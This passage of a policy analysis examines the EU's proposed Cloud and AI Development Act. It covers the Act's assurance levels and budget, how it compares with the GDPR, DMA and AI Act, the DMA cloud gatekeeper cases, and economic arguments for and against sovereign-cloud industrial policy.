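| New rules for companies | 16–28, 31 | Cloud providers, and perhaps later banks and energy companies |

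The remaining articles cover national strategies, monitoring, open source, definitions and final provisions. Only the measures in the first row would pay for new technology, and they are weak. The matching rule would redistribute existing computing time, and strategic projects would get a status but no budget.

This choice of tools follows from what the EU can do. Its budget is only about 1% of its economy, but it can write rules for 27 countries. Public bodies spend perhaps €7 billion a year on cloud services, so a rule on this spending could redirect far more money than the Commission could hand out.

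### How it differs from the GDPR, the DMA and the AI Act

| Law | Who has duties | Does ownership matter? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Almost any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU | No | 4% of worldwide turnover, or €20 million if higher |
| Digital Markets Act (DMA) | Large platforms that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers" | No | 10% of worldwide turnover, 20% for repeat breaches |
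| AI Act | Companies that develop or use AI systems, depending on the risk | No | 7% of worldwide turnover, or €35 million if higher |
| Cloud and AI Development Act (proposed) | Public bodies and the cloud providers that sell to them | Yes, above all at levels 3 and 4 | Each Member State would decide |

An American company that obeys the first three laws can keep all its European customers. Under the Act, it could meet every technical criterion and still be unable to compete for a level 3 contract. The European Commission makes a similar distinction in its memorandum. It says that the DMA regulates how gatekeepers behave but does not promote sovereign services, and that the Data Act's rules on switching providers do "not build the road" to a European cloud sector.

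The Act's enforcement system is much less new than its aim. Like the GDPR, the Act would rely on national authorities, a lead supervisor in the provider's home country and fines. This approach could hurt small companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15% and the vendors' market became 17% more concentrated. Google gained ground even though the GDPR is neutral about nationality. The Act is not neutral, but large companies would also find its audits easiest to afford.

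### A budget of €35 million

The European Commission expects the Act to cost the EU budget €34.6 million from 2028 to 2034, or about €5 million a year. Staff account for €25.2 million of that. Public bodies would pay a further €54.3 million in fees for joint purchasing and the EuroCloud Federation, about 61% of the combined total. The Commission would not set up the joint purchasing system without the fees for it.

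The Commission plans 25 full-time posts, 15 of which would go to people it already employs. The memorandum lists 9 permanent posts and 16 contract staff, but the financial statement lists 11 and 14. This team would draft guidance and delegated acts, run joint tenders, advise governments on acceleration zones, commission a yearly study of computing capacity and check a sample of recognised cloud services. By comparison, the Commission's AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act and also supports AI development, has had more than 125 staff.

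National authorities would do most of the supervision, so 25 people could be enough. But the Commission would make some of the hardest decisions itself, including those on disputes between countries over a provider's level and on the recognition of associated third countries.

The €34.6 million covers administration and platforms. Other EU programmes, mainly the proposed European Competitiveness Fund, would have to fund the research projects under the eight grand challenges.

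### What the European Competitiveness Fund could add

The Commission proposed the fund in July 2025 as part of the EU's 2028–2034 budget. It would have four "policy windows", one of them for digital technology, and could offer grants, loans, equity and guarantees. A company could get a research grant and later an investment from the same fund, instead of applying to separate programmes, as it must today.

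The Commission has proposed €51.5 billion over seven years for the digital window. The whole budget would be nearly €2 trillion, of which €1.8 trillion would fund programmes and the rest would repay pandemic debt, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission 2028-2034 budget proposal includes substantial increase for cyber digital programmes*. The digital window would therefore get just under 3% of the programme money. The Act's cloud and AI projects would have to share the window's funding with chips, networks and the AI gigafactories.

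None of this money is certain, because the 27 governments have to agree on the budget unanimously and Parliament has to consent. Germany rejected the proposed increase on the day the Commission presented it. EU leaders gave themselves until the end of 2026 to reach a deal. A smaller fund would hurt the research part of the Act most. It would hardly affect the assurance levels and purchasing duties, since public bodies would pay for those out of their own budgets.

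| Source of money | Amount | Rough amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed EU digital window | €51.5 billion, 2028–2034 | €7 billion |
| Japanese public support for AI and chips | ¥10 trillion, up to fiscal year 2030 | €8 billion |
| South Korea's National Growth Fund | 150 trillion won over five years | €18 billion |
| Private AI investment in the United States in 2024, as counted by Stanford University's AI Index | $109 billion | €100 billion |
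| Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2025 | $24 billion in three months | €83 billion at that rate |

These amounts are not directly comparable, because the EU figure excludes spending by national governments, while the Korean fund includes private money and also covers batteries and biotechnology. Even so, Japan, with about a fifth of the EU's economic output, plans to spend slightly more per year than the whole digital window would. Alphabet alone invested about as much in a month as the window would provide in a year.

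So the EU cannot outspend the American companies, which strengthens the case for concentrating the money on narrower fields such as industrial AI.

### The AI Act slows down

If the EU were replacing regulation with industrial policy, its existing rules should be getting weaker. This is partly true of the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" to postpone and simplify some of the AI Act's duties, arguing among other things that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

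The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Take Effect August 2026* reports that the Council agreed to delay them by 16 months for stand-alone systems, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for products, to 2 August 2028. The Commission also proposed lighter paperwork for mid-sized companies and wanted to drop the general duty on companies to ensure their staff understand AI.

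The duties that the omnibus postponed remain law. It also kept the bans on certain uses of AI and the obligations on developers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The omnibus therefore fits a policy of making rules cheaper to follow better than a policy of abandoning them.

### The cloud investigations point the other way

The EU is adding regulation in cloud computing. On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened three investigations under the DMA. Two concern whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should count as gatekeepers, and the third concerns whether the DMA's duties suit cloud services.

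On 25 June 2026, three weeks after it proposed the Act, the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft its preliminary view that their cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Neither service meets the DMA's usual thresholds, which include 45 million monthly users in the EU. Those thresholds suit consumer platforms better than services sold to companies. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) instead cites their entrenched customer bases, high switching costs and investments that seem to have outpaced those of competitors. It also finds that the companies appear to keep much of the new demand created by AI within their own ecosystems.

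The Commission planned to adopt the designations in November, though the date could slip, according to the Bloomberg report cited in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026). No final decision had been reported by early December. Once designated, the companies would have six months to comply. They could not favour their own products, and would have to make their services work with rívals' services and let customers move their data elsewhere. If they were designated around the turn of the year, these duties would apply from mid-2027, about a year and a half before the Act could apply.

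Amazon argues that the Data Act already regulates the cloud and that more rules could deter investment in Europe. ICLE adds that Britain examined the same companies and settled for voluntary commitments, and that the Commission wants to designate them while it is still studying whether the DMA's duties fit. ICLE's second point is good. The third investigation has an 18-month timetable, according to IBTimes UK's *EU Launches DMA Investigation into US Hyperscalers over Market Power*. It would run until May 2027 and could lead to updated duties, so Amazon and Microsoft might have to adapt to one set of rules and then to another. Amazon's point about the Data Act is weaker, because the Act makes it easier to leave a provider but does not stop the provider from favouring its own software.

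The Commission's announcement also lists "Europe's strategic autonomy" among the reasons for keeping cloud markets open, a reason an ordinary competition case would not need. The EU is still regulating, but it increasingly justifies regulation by the possible benefits to European industry.

### Why the market might need help

In an answer to Parliament, the European Commission (2026) justifies intervention by pointing to the infrastructure investment gap identified in the Draghi report. A gap does not prove that the market has failed, because investors may expect poor returns. Economists usually also ask why private decisions would lead to a bad result for everyone.

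Lock-in is one possible reason to prefer European suppliers. The Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* accuses Amazon and Microsoft of using their dominance to trap customers, keep out competitors and overcharge European businesses and governments. But if this is the main problem, the DMA and the Data Act are the right remedies and the preference is unnecessary.

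A better argument for the Act is that it could solve a coordination problem. Providers won't build new services without customers, who won't come until the services exist. Public bodies could break that deadlock by acting as anchor customers.

Security is the strongest reason for industrial policy. Dependence on foreign suppliers builds up through thousands of purchases that are harmless on their own. No town is charged for the risk its purchases add, so none has a reason to pay more to reduce it. Funding an alternative supplier works like insurance, and it can be worthwhile even if that supplier never becomes as cheap as Amazon.

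The argument from scale is that European companies would become competitive if they could grow first. Juhász found some historical support for this in Napoleon's blockade, which kept British yarn out of parts of France. The better-protected regions mechanised cotton spinning faster and kept their advantage after the blockade ended. The services at levels 3 and 4 might be worth €700 million a year, about two thirds of OVHcloud's annual revenue. That would transform a single company but do much less if it were split among ten in different countries.

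EPRS also warns that weak AI development in the EU could hurt other industries by slowing their digitalisation. This is an argument for using good AI, wherever it is developed. An Italian machine maker benefits from a better model even if the developer is based outside the EU, as long as nobody cuts off access. The risk of losing access is again a security concern.

### Why it might fail anyway

Critics reply that governments are bad at choosing which companies and technologies to support, and that protected companies have less reason to improve. In cloud computing, France tried backing chosen companies in 2012, when the state agreed to put up to €75 million into each of two "sovereign" providers, Cloudwatt and Numergy, which large French companies ran. Neither found enough customers. Orange took over Cloudwatt, which it closed in 2020, and the telecoms company SFR absorbed Numergy.

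Supporters of the Act can fairly answer that Cloudwatt had capital but lacked guaranteed customers, while the Act would provide customers and hardly any capital. The French computer maker CII is a harder case for them. Under the Plan Calcul of 1966, it received both subsidies and preferential public orders, but it remained dependent on the state and in 1976 merged with Honeywell Bull, an American-controlled rival.

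Airbus, the usual counterexample, became Boeing's equal with decades of financing from European governments. But it had to sell to airlines that could buy from Boeing instead, so it found out quickly when its aircraft weren't good enough. The Act has no comparable test, because a provider could survive on level 3 contracts without ever winning a private customer. Reporting how much business recognised European providers win outside the public sector would at least show whether this was happening.

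### What each argument predicts

| Argument | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Lock-in | Customers move once switching is cheap, even without a preference for European providers |
| Coordination | European providers use public orders to develop services that private companies also buy |
| Security | Fewer critical systems depend on one foreign government, but costs rise and market shares may hardly change |
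| Scale | The difference in price and range between European and American services narrows as the European providers grow |
| Cost | Services at levels 3 and 4 stay more expensive than similar services at level 1 |
| Weak incentives | European providers gain public contracts but no private customers, and lobby for more protected sectors |

Several of these could be true at once. A law could work as insurance without creating competitive companies, which would be a failure under the Commission's 30% market share target.

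The prediction about lock-in will be the first to become testable. From 12 January 2027, the Data Act will prohibit cloud providers from charging customers for switching, and the DMA duties could follow within months. If customers still don't switch, high exit costs were probably not the main obstacle, and the case for guaranteed public orders becomes stronger. Parliament and Council could have some of this evidence before they finish negotiating the Act.
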